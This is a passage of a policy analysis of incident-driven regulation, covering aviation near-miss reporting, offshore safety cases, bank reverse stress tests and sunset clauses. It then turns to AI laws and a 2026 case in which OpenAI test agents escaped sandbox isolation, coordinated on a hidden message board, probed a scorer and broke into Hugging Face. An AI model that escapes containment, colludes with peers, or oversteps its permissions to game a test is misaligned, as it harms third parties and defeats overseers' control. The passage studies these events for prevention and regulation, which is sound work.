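- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they should have known about it.

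Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one of them may phone the sender for details. If the report describes a hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. They return the part of the form that identifies the sender and destroy the original. The most useful reports go into a public database. One alert in 2023 concerned a place in the Chicago area where aircraft circle while they wait. The pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the circuit, and the FAA arranged to correct them.

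Near-miss reporting is most useful when a mistake usually does no harm. Suppose a confusing chart occasionally misleads crews, and one in 50 of these cases ends in a crash. If crews report one in ten of the harmless cases, the regulator has an 83% chance of receiving a report before the first crash. If they report only one in a hundred, the chance falls to 33%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on protecting crews from punishment so that they are willing to report.

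By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts. NASA says it also contributed to the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical stages of a flight, and to collision-warning equipment. But NASA is describing its own programme, and it acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Monthly reports rose from about 400 in the early days to about 8,800 in 2023, but reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't measure how dangerous flying is.

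The system fails when people do not recognise a hazard, or when a new type of failure causes a disaster the first time it happens. NASA has no authority to correct anything itself, so the system also depends on other organisations to act. Warnings alone may achieve little, as with the control rods at Ignalina.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

An explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. The British government first responded narrowly, with regulations in 1989 on emergency valves for pipelines. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, then recommended a much broader approach, which became law in 1992.

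Under that law, the operator of every platform and the owner of every mobile rig in British waters must write a safety case. It must show that the company has adequate systems for managing safety and that it has reduced, or will reduce, the risk of major accidents as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, assesses each safety case. From 30 November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation without an accepted one.

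The 1989 rule specified a piece of equipment, whereas a safety case sets a goal and leaves the company to identify the hazards, including those no legislator has thought of. A duty to identify hazards would have covered the unregulated deep-water techniques at Macondo from the day companies adopted them.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) gives some early evidence. By March 1995, HSE assessors had raised 13 problems that companies had to resolve before their safety cases could be accepted, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. As a result, some companies installed new equipment or improved the fire protection on escape routes.

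HSE also compared the estimated risks on 13 installations before and after the work companies had planned. Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70%. But three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement, and the other ten together reduced expected deaths by only about half a death a year. These figures come from risk calculations in the safety cases rather than accident records, and HSE thought other changes since Piper Alpha had very probably contributed. The regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

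Sceptics in the industry complained of a "mountain of paperwork" that brought no real improvement. Researchers from Aberdeen University, who surveyed 21 companies for HSE, found some support for the complaint. Drilling company managers said the regulations responded to a fire on a large production platform and had little relevance to their work. One manager objected to writing separate safety cases for installations of identical design. Companies often hired outside contractors to calculate the risks.

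The researchers also received questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers. Nearly a quarter believed safety cases were instructions from HSE to the companies, and few had taken an active part in preparing them. Workers are unlikely to change what they do because of a document they don't understand. Even so, 72% said the requirement made them more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks, and one manager said it "forced us to go back to first principles".

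The hundreds of problems the assessors found suggest the exercise was more than paperwork, at least in its first years. A greater weakness is that the regulated company supplies the analysis. It may overlook a hazard or play down one that would be expensive to fix, and the regulator needs enough skilled people to notice. New Zealand's mining inspectorate had too few before the Pike River explosion.

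### Starting from the loss

An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario and can miss the real danger if that scenario is wrong. The Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario, for example, would have missed the danger at Silicon Valley Bank. A reverse stress test starts with the damage, which in the purest form of the test is the bank's collapse, and works back to events that could cause it.

The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a milder version with 110 banks in 2026. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains that each bank had to assume that its core capital ratio, which is its most reliable capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets, had fallen by at least three percentage points. For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €15 billion of core capital, that would mean a loss of about €3 billion. Each bank then had to describe geopolitical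 events that could cause the loss, trace their effects through its loans and trading, and say how it would respond. Banks could not assume any new government support.

The ECB asked each bank which scenario would hurt it most, instead of guessing. The banks' answers varied widely and included wars, energy shortages, sanctions and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

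The exercise exposed weaknesses in the banks' methods too. Several banks assumed that they would lose the capital with hardly any effect on their cash, although capital losses and cash shortages tend to occur together in a crisis, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. Many banks also planned the same remedies. About 40% would sell loans or other assets, which is much harder when other banks are selling too. Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the required loss. These banks may be unusually safe, or their models may underestimate the damage a shock would do.

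Even this test took its main number from past crises. The ECB chose three percentage points because banking sectors hit by crises in the previous 15 to 20 years typically lost about 2.25 to 2.5 points in a year. It also limited the exercise to geopolitical risk, so a bank whose main danger was fraud by its own managers could do the test well and learn little about that fraud. Many of the chosen events were already in the news, which fits the research on availability.

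These results show how banks' models behave, and there is no comparable evidence that reverse tests prevent failures. Managers could also change the assumptions when they dislike a result, as Silicon Valley Bank's managers did with their internal tests. The ECB can discourage this somewhat, because it may raise a bank's capital requirement if the bank's methods are poor. It limited the extra work by letting the exercise replace a reverse test that the banks already had to do.

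### Laws that expire

A useful test can disappear once memories of a crisis fade. The law professor John Coffee thinks the stress-testing provision may have been the most useful part of the Dodd–Frank Act, and that its later rollback was predictable (Coffee, 2018). This seems to favour permanent rules, but permanence also protects bad rules, so some scholars want crisis laws to include a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless the legislature renews them.

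Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that laws written in haste after a crisis contain mistakes, and that changing markets can make even a good rule unsuitable. Yet correcting a law requires the agreement of the House of Representatives, the Senate and usually the president. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from a costly audit requirement in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which it had passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals.

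Romano proposes that such laws expire after five or six years. Each law would include criteria, set in advance, for judging it, such as whether it had made banks sounder at a reasonable cost. A panel of independent experts would recommend renewal, revision or repeal, and committees in Congress could not prevent a vote on the recommendation.

In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed sunset laws for reviewing government agencies. The reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved the way others worked. Enthusiasm had faded by 1990 because the reviews took so much time and money, although more than 20 states still use some form of them. Romano acknowledges that the research is limited and mostly qualitative. The research also concerns agencies that people considered wasteful, which are easier to assess than a law meant to prevent a rare crisis.

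The main objection to a sunset clause is that it gives industry a set date on which to weaken the rules. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that investors are numerous and poorly organised, while financial firms are well funded and persistent. A crisis briefly gives investors the advantage. Afterwards, regulators apply the new law half-heartedly and legislators eventually erode it, a pattern Coffee calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". According to Romano, Coffee expects financial firms to dominate a sunset review and believes that regulators correct the worst flaws in crisis laws without one.

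Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby constantly, and that financial firms often disagree with each other. A review with public hearings would be harder for one group to control than an agency's own revisions. This is a reasonable answer about lobbying, but it does not fully address deadlock. Opponents of a permanent law have to win a vote to repeal it, while opponents of a law with a sunset clause only have to block its renewal.

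Suppose the House, the Senate and the president decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of supporting a good law and a 30% chance of supporting a bad one. All three must agree to repeal a permanent law or to renew an expiring one.

| | Chance that a good law survives | Chance that a bad law survives |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent law | 99% | 66% |
| Law with a sunset clause | 51% | 3% |

The sunset clause removes nearly all the bad laws and about half of the good ones. If keeping a good law matters as much as ending a bad one, the clause is worthwhile only when more than about 43% of crisis laws are bad. In reality the three would influence each other, and most laws have both good and bad parts. Renewal may also be harder than the example assumes, because the coalitions behind financial laws are "rarely built to last", according to *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021).

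Romano discusses an alternative from Stephen Breyer, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court. Breyer would also force a vote on the review's recommendation, but the programme would continue if Congress did not adopt it. Romano prefers to keep the expiry date and limit debate, so that a minority could not block renewal. For rules against rare disasters, Breyer's version looks safer. If a disaster happens on average once in 50 years, the chance of one in the five years before a review is about 10%, so reviewers will usually see five years of costs and no disaster, whether or not the rule works.

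Legislators rarely choose either version for crisis laws. A sunset clause gives a future Congress control over the law, and Romano suspects that politicians dislike suggesting that a law bearing their names might need correction. The USA PATRIOT Act did include a sunset clause, partly because members of both parties were uneasy about the new police powers.

### Standards that change without a new treaty

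Treaties are even harder to revise than national laws, as Switzerland found when it tried to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Some treaties avoid this problem by leaving technical details to a standing body. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, can change the treaty's technical annexes by a two-thirds vote. A country that does not follow a standard must tell ICAO how its rules differ.

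According to NASA's briefing, ICAO revised its annex on accidents and created a new one that covers voluntary incident reporting by member states. A practice the United States adopted after one crash therefore became part of international aviation standards without a new treaty.

The Basel Committee was not created by a treaty, but its members put its standards into national law. It can revise the standards whenever its members agree, as it did in 2024 with the interest-rate shocks that banks use. Agreement can still be slow. Romano notes that the second Basel accord took from 1998 to 2004.

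Agreement may also depend more on bargaining than on evidence. In the first accord, Japanese negotiators wanted one kind of asset to count towards core capital, the Americans another, and the French and Germans a third. All three counted, and the third accord gave each the same 10% limit. Romano sees no economic reason to treat them alike.

A shared standard can spread a mistake as well as a lesson. The accords required banks to hold little capital against home mortgages, and Romano argues that this encouraged banks in many countries to hold the same assets, so a fall in the value of American mortgages became a global crisis. If each country had written its own rules, some would probably have made different mistakes.

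The public also has little control over such bodies. Romano objects to letting unelected officials revise laws through decisions that are often hidden, or "so technical as to be beyond public comprehension". Romano was writing about American agencies, but the problem is at least as serious for an international committee, which no single country's voters can replace.

Romano would let a country depart from the Basel rules, to reduce the risk that countries all make the same mistake. The country would submit a forecast of the effect on financial stability, and other regulators would have to approve the change unless they found concrete evidence that it would increase the risk to the whole system. They would then monitor the results and publish all the documents. Publication is a sensible requirement for any standing body. The presumption of approval is harder to defend, because Romano also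 argues that nobody can reliably predict which activities will endanger the system. If so, regulators may not find concrete evidence until the damage has begun.

### What each design needs

| Design | What it can detect | Who must supply information | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reporting | Hazards that cause harmless mistakes before they cause a disaster | Pilots and other front-line staff | Analysts to read the reports, and some unpunished violations |
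| Safety cases | Hazards at a particular site, if the company looks for them | The operator | Over £1 billion in the North Sea by 1995, and skilled assessors |
| Reverse stress tests | Events that could cause a chosen loss | Each bank | Staff time, which is small if the test replaces another one |
| Planned review and sunset clauses | Faults in an existing rule | Independent experts, with data from agencies and firms | Repeated reviews, and the possible loss of good rules |
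| Standing bodies | Outdated standards and risks that members raise | National regulators and industry | Slow bargaining, weak public control and shared mistakes |

Governments could adopt any of these designs before a disaster, but they have often waited for one. Tony Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, observed that it often takes a major accident to draw attention to weak rules (Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*). Safety cases are the clearest example. American officials could have copied the British system at any time in the 1990s. Hopkins recounts in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that a presidential commission recommended something similar only after the Macondo blowout in 2010. Three large oil companies had not waited for that recommendation, and told the Aberdeen researchers that they already used the approach worldwide.

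Near-miss reporting has a similar history. The need for a national system came up at the 1958 hearings on creating the FAA, but the United States set one up only after the TWA crash. Once it existed, extending it was much easier. Britain started its own version in 1982 and Canada in 1985, and NASA later added a form for drone operators.

The other three designs depend less on a recent disaster. Congress wrote stress tests into American law through Dodd–Frank, which it passed in response to a crisis, but the ECB ran its 2026 exercise under existing powers. States passed sunset laws in the 1970s in response to complaints about waste, although Romano's proposal applies only to laws produced by a crisis. The Basel Committee was created because of Herstatt's failure, but it began work on its second accord without a banking crisis in its member countries.

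A disaster therefore seems to matter much more for creating a reporting system or a duty to analyse hazards than for extending one. The months after an accident may be the best chance to introduce such a measure, even if most people are asking only for a fix to the part that failed.

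## AI rules that followed particular incidents

No AI accident has yet done harm on the scale of Chernobyl or SARS, but legislators have written rules in response to smaller incidents. A European ban on apps that make fake nude pictures and a California law on companion chatbots are in force. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has so far led mainly to a bill, a lawsuit and proposals.

### Fake nude pictures

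Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced sexualised images of many real women and some children.

In September 2023, girls as young as 11 in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys they knew had used an app to make fake nude pictures of them. Although this danger was already known when the EU adopted its AI Act the following year, the Act required people to label such fakes but did not ban the tools.

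After the Grok scandal, legislators added a ban on nudification apps to the Digital Omnibus, an amendment they were already negotiating, mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, about seven months after the scandal, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

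The ban is a design rule that addresses the underlying hazard, because it targets the tools themselves. But the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators delayed these duties because the technical standards for those systems were not ready. Still, they acted within months on a harm that was in the news while postponing the more general duties.

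### Chatbots and suicidal teenagers

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play friends, partners and fictional characters. His mother sued the company that October. Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced Senate Bill 243 in January 2025. In April, a 16-year-old in California killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, about 20 months after the first death, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

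SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If the company knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

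These duties mostly address warning and response, since they apply once a conversation has become dangerous or very long. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a broader bill that, like the measure that failed in 1986, dealt with the underlying hazard. It would have stopped companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or disordered eating. Newsom feared the bill would in effect ban children from using such products.

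### What happened in July 2026

In spring 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. The models' agents worked in sandboxes, which are virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. Many of the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

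| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Heavy use by agents causes an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the service, which erases the notes, and resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents in the tests set up a new message board and regain internet access |
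| 10–12 July | Agents find login details for Hugging Face and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, which have also broken into one of its own research clusters |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

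The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to find and use security weaknesses in software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

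OpenAI describes cheating by looking up solutions as a primary cause of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the answers but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The disagreement matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive that Wijk and colleagues describe.

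Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But most of those on the board at the height of the attack joined it, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that paused to consider whether it had permission, then continued after another agent posted "GO".

The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the May warnings, the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's planned remedies. The public record on those matters still depends largely on OpenAI. The researchers took no payment and received more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

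### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's account covers all five parts of the failure, and the company has made or begun changes that address most of them.

| Part | What went wrong | OpenAI's change |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying hazard | Training had reinforced some complex forms of cheating, and agents rarely gave up | Training that rewards agents for stopping safely or asking for help |
| Trigger | Agents faced tasks that they could not solve | Training to recognise and report broken tasks |
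| Spread of harm | Agents could communicate and reach the internet | Stronger isolation of agents and networks |
| Warning | Staff did not pass on the signs from May, and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests | Compulsory monitoring, with automatic alerts |
| Response | The tests ran until 19 July | For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |

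OpenAI had left several existing protections out of the tests to measure what the models could do. In a later experiment, the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is weaker than it sounds because the investigators had improved their monitoring methods using what they learned from this incident, and a known attack is easier to recognise than a new one.

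OpenAI paused part of its training, and in August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that future incidents may not resemble it. But its changes apply only to OpenAI, and the company can reverse them.

### The bill that was already written

When the agents broke into Hugging Face, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI safety. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes a voluntary framework that officials and companies were working on under a June executive order. That summer, Amazon had reported a way around the safeguards on a model from Anthropic, and the government responded with export controls. Officials and companies had no agreed scale for how serious such a weakness was, and one of Axios' sources thought a scale might have made the controls unnecessary.

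Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a broad draft law on 4 June. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, became the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* dates the bill to 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure. The bill was formally introduced on 23 July.

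Most of the work behind the bill was therefore done before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, but the bill still benefited from the timing. In the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week".

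The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new official in the Commerce Department, where the June draft had allowed 15 days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or copies them.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
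- A developer loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The list includes losing control of a model but sets no such threshold for it, so it could still count even if nobody is hurt.

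Other duties depend on a company's size. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit each year. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety continuously. If that body finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it too has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

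The 72-hour reporting deadline would have made little difference in late July, because OpenAI disclosed its involvement two days after its own alert. The duty might have helped much more in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, if the company had treated its agents' forbidden internet access as a loss of control. How well the rule guards against a repeat depends heavily on whether it covers near misses, which the 1986 notification duty did not.

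### A lawsuit, a pledge and a plan

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, just under four months after the company's disclosure. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A state can sue without a new rule, so legislators don't have to predict the accident. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a court may take years to decide what precautions OpenAI should have taken.

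The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the only international text among the responses. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

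In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes binding rules that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan followed the incident but only partly responds to it, since the waiting period concerns how fast AI can speed up its own development.

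| Measure | Relation to the July incident | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Draft published in June, bill released on the day of the disclosure | Not yet law |
| California's lawsuit | A direct response | Filed, with no judgment |
| Paris Call | Signed almost four months later | Voluntary |
| Amodei's plan | Published about four months later | A proposal |

LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows it waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of an updated summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

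In another House bill, Nathaniel Moran of Texas proposes a seven-day deadline for reporting dangerous AI incidents. According to PYMNTS, the Commerce Department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours.

### How the mix differs from 1986

The measures fall into four groups: notification rules, design rules, testing and liability. The first two terms mean the same as before. Testing means assessing a model or a company before harm occurs, and liability means that a company pays for harm it has caused. The table leaves out fines for breaking a rule. It includes SB 53, a 2025 California law, although that law did not follow an incident.

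| Measure | Notification | Testing | Design | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | | | Bans the tools | |
| SB 243 | Yearly reports | | Crisis protocol, reminders for children | Private lawsuits |
| SB 53 | Incidents, usually within 15 days | Companies assess their own risks | | |
| FRONTIER Act | Incidents, within 72 hours | Audits and outside assessment | Emergency orders to suspend a model | |
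| California's lawsuit | | | | Claim against OpenAI |
| Paris Call | Shared alerts | Outside testing | | |
| Amodei's plan | | Outside testing, evaluators inside companies | Power to block training, waiting period | |
| Conventions of 1986 | Nuclear accidents | | | |

The largest change since 1986 is in testing. The countries with the most reactors mostly refused to let outsiders check their plants, whereas three of the four responses since July include outside testing. AI companies may accept outside testing more easily because some already invite it, as OpenAI did in August. Their consent also matters less than those countries' did, because a government can impose a law on companies, while a treaty binds only the countries that agree to it.

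The two cases are more alike in design. None of the main duties in the new measures specifies how to isolate an agent during a test, and that isolation is what failed in July. OpenAI is improving the isolation itself, much as Soviet engineers modified their reactors without a treaty. Officials can use the emergency orders and the power to block training to stop a dangerous project, but they must first recognise the danger.

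The Paris Call came sooner after the July incident than the two 1986 treaties did after Chernobyl, but unlike the treaties, it is not binding. The stronger duties proposed since July are in national legislation and would not require a developer in another country to warn anyone.

### Rules that did not need an incident

No particular accident prompted California to pass SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

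SB 53 covers a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified under that provision. The break-in might have qualified as deception that defeats a developer's controls, but only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's shorter definition would close this gap. The Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors name SB 53 among the laws they have in mind.

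Laws passed in calm times are also biased, toward modest rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest bills, which mirrored what companies already did, became law while the strictest failed. Balleisen's conditions for significant reform would roughly predict this, since there had been no severe harm to overcome opposition.

Public attention can also prompt new rules without a disaster. A hand-coded count of AI regulation from 2015 to 2025 shows about 0.15 regulatory events a month before ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and 1.00 a month afterwards. The period after the launch also had the largest rise in internet searches about AI and the most positive sustained news coverage, so alarm cannot fully explain the increase. When the analysis controlled for searches, the amount of news coverage did not help predict regulation.

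The same data do not show that attention caused the rules. Statistical tests were inconclusive, and new products, public interest and regulation may have grown at the same time. The count also gives a guideline the same weight as a major law.

Existing legal powers seem to have affected how fast governments responded to ChatGPT. Italy's privacy regulator restricted it 120 days after its launch, using an existing data protection law. The American president issued an executive order on AI 334 days after the launch. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act 373 days after the launch, even though the Commission had proposed it in 2021. In the period between the launch and the agreement, they added a chapter on general-purpose models.

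### Premature, self-serving or too weak

One objection to the new proposals is that they may come before the causes are understood. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to trace such misbehaviour to its origins in training, and to check whether a developer's planned fixes address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months. Until then, a detailed law on how to train or contain agents could focus on the wrong cause, as the first Chernobyl report did. This objection applies less to rules requiring developers to report incidents or admit outside testers, since neither depends on knowing the cause.

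*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. There are grounds for that suspicion. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) records that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, weeks before the break-in. The blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A company that already has safety teams and outside evaluators can comply with such rules more cheaply than a new competitor can.

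The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties would apply to only about five companies, so they are unlikely to protect those companies from smaller rivals. Amodei's waiting period would also delay Anthropic whenever it had the strongest model. Large developers would more plausibly benefit from the limits on state law, which would replace several sets of rules with one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects to those limits and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but thought it "should not be passed" without narrower limits on state law and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill narrowed the limits.

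Enforcement may be the bill's main weakness. As introduced, it provided no money for the new official in the Commerce Department and no power to demand documents after an incident. The federal government's existing centre for AI standards has a budget of $15 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year for the work it already has. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, told Axios that the government had failed to recruit and keep technical experts. Without them, officials would receive reports within 72 hours but might not be able to judge which ones required action.

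## Would rules written after one AI incident catch the next?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Union already required AI companies to report serious incidents. A year earlier, only the EU and China had such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). EU legislators had written their definition of a serious incident for a different kind of AI, so the break-in tested how well an existing rule covers a new failure.

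### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The European Commission first designed the AI Act to regulate AI systems, which are products with a particular use, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT's launch, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, which companies build into many different products. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators kept the older definition of a serious incident, which was written for AI systems.

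The definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four kinds of harm. The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The right-hand column follows LawAI's analysis.

| Kind of harm | Does the Hugging Face break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to health | No, nobody was hurt |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law |
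| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Nothing public suggests a serious enough breach |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Probably not, because "property" seems to mean physical objects |

On this wording, OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack, but a different reading of "property" would change that. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), treats the breach as "a direct harm to property and organizational assets". Entries are not official OECD views, but the European Commission wants its reporting guidance for high-risk systems to align with the OECD's work, and the two seem to differ on this point.

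The Commission has tried to fill the gap with its guidelines on general-purpose models, which interpret "serious incident" to include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model". That phrase might cover only attacks on a model. LawAI argues that it should also cover attacks by a model, since one of the Commission's examples is a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. LawAI's reading is sensible, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

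A second obstacle is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research or development before release. The main model behind the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model on 9 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act, but Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack likely falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before release. That conclusion will be harder to dispute if only internal models take part in the next attack.

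OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the law partly explains the difference. A reporting duty is an unreliable source of warnings when it depends this much on how each company interprets the law.

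An older, more general law covered the new failure better. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that British and European data protection law requires organisations to report a breach of personal data even without a human attacker. That law defines a breach by what happens to the data, so its drafters did not have to foresee AI agents. However, it covers only personal data, and the main duty falls on whoever holds the data, which here was Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

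LawAI also found it unclear whether laws in California, New York and Illinois required OpenAI to report the break-in. It recommends that California make certain events reportable whether or not they cause harm, including a cyberattack by a model and a model's evasion of its developer's controls. Those categories closely match the July attack. Two of LawAI's other proposals would cover a wider range of events. One would let the state's emergency office add categories without new legislation, and the other would require developers to report near misses and anything else they consider important to public safety.

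### Incidents with no single culprit

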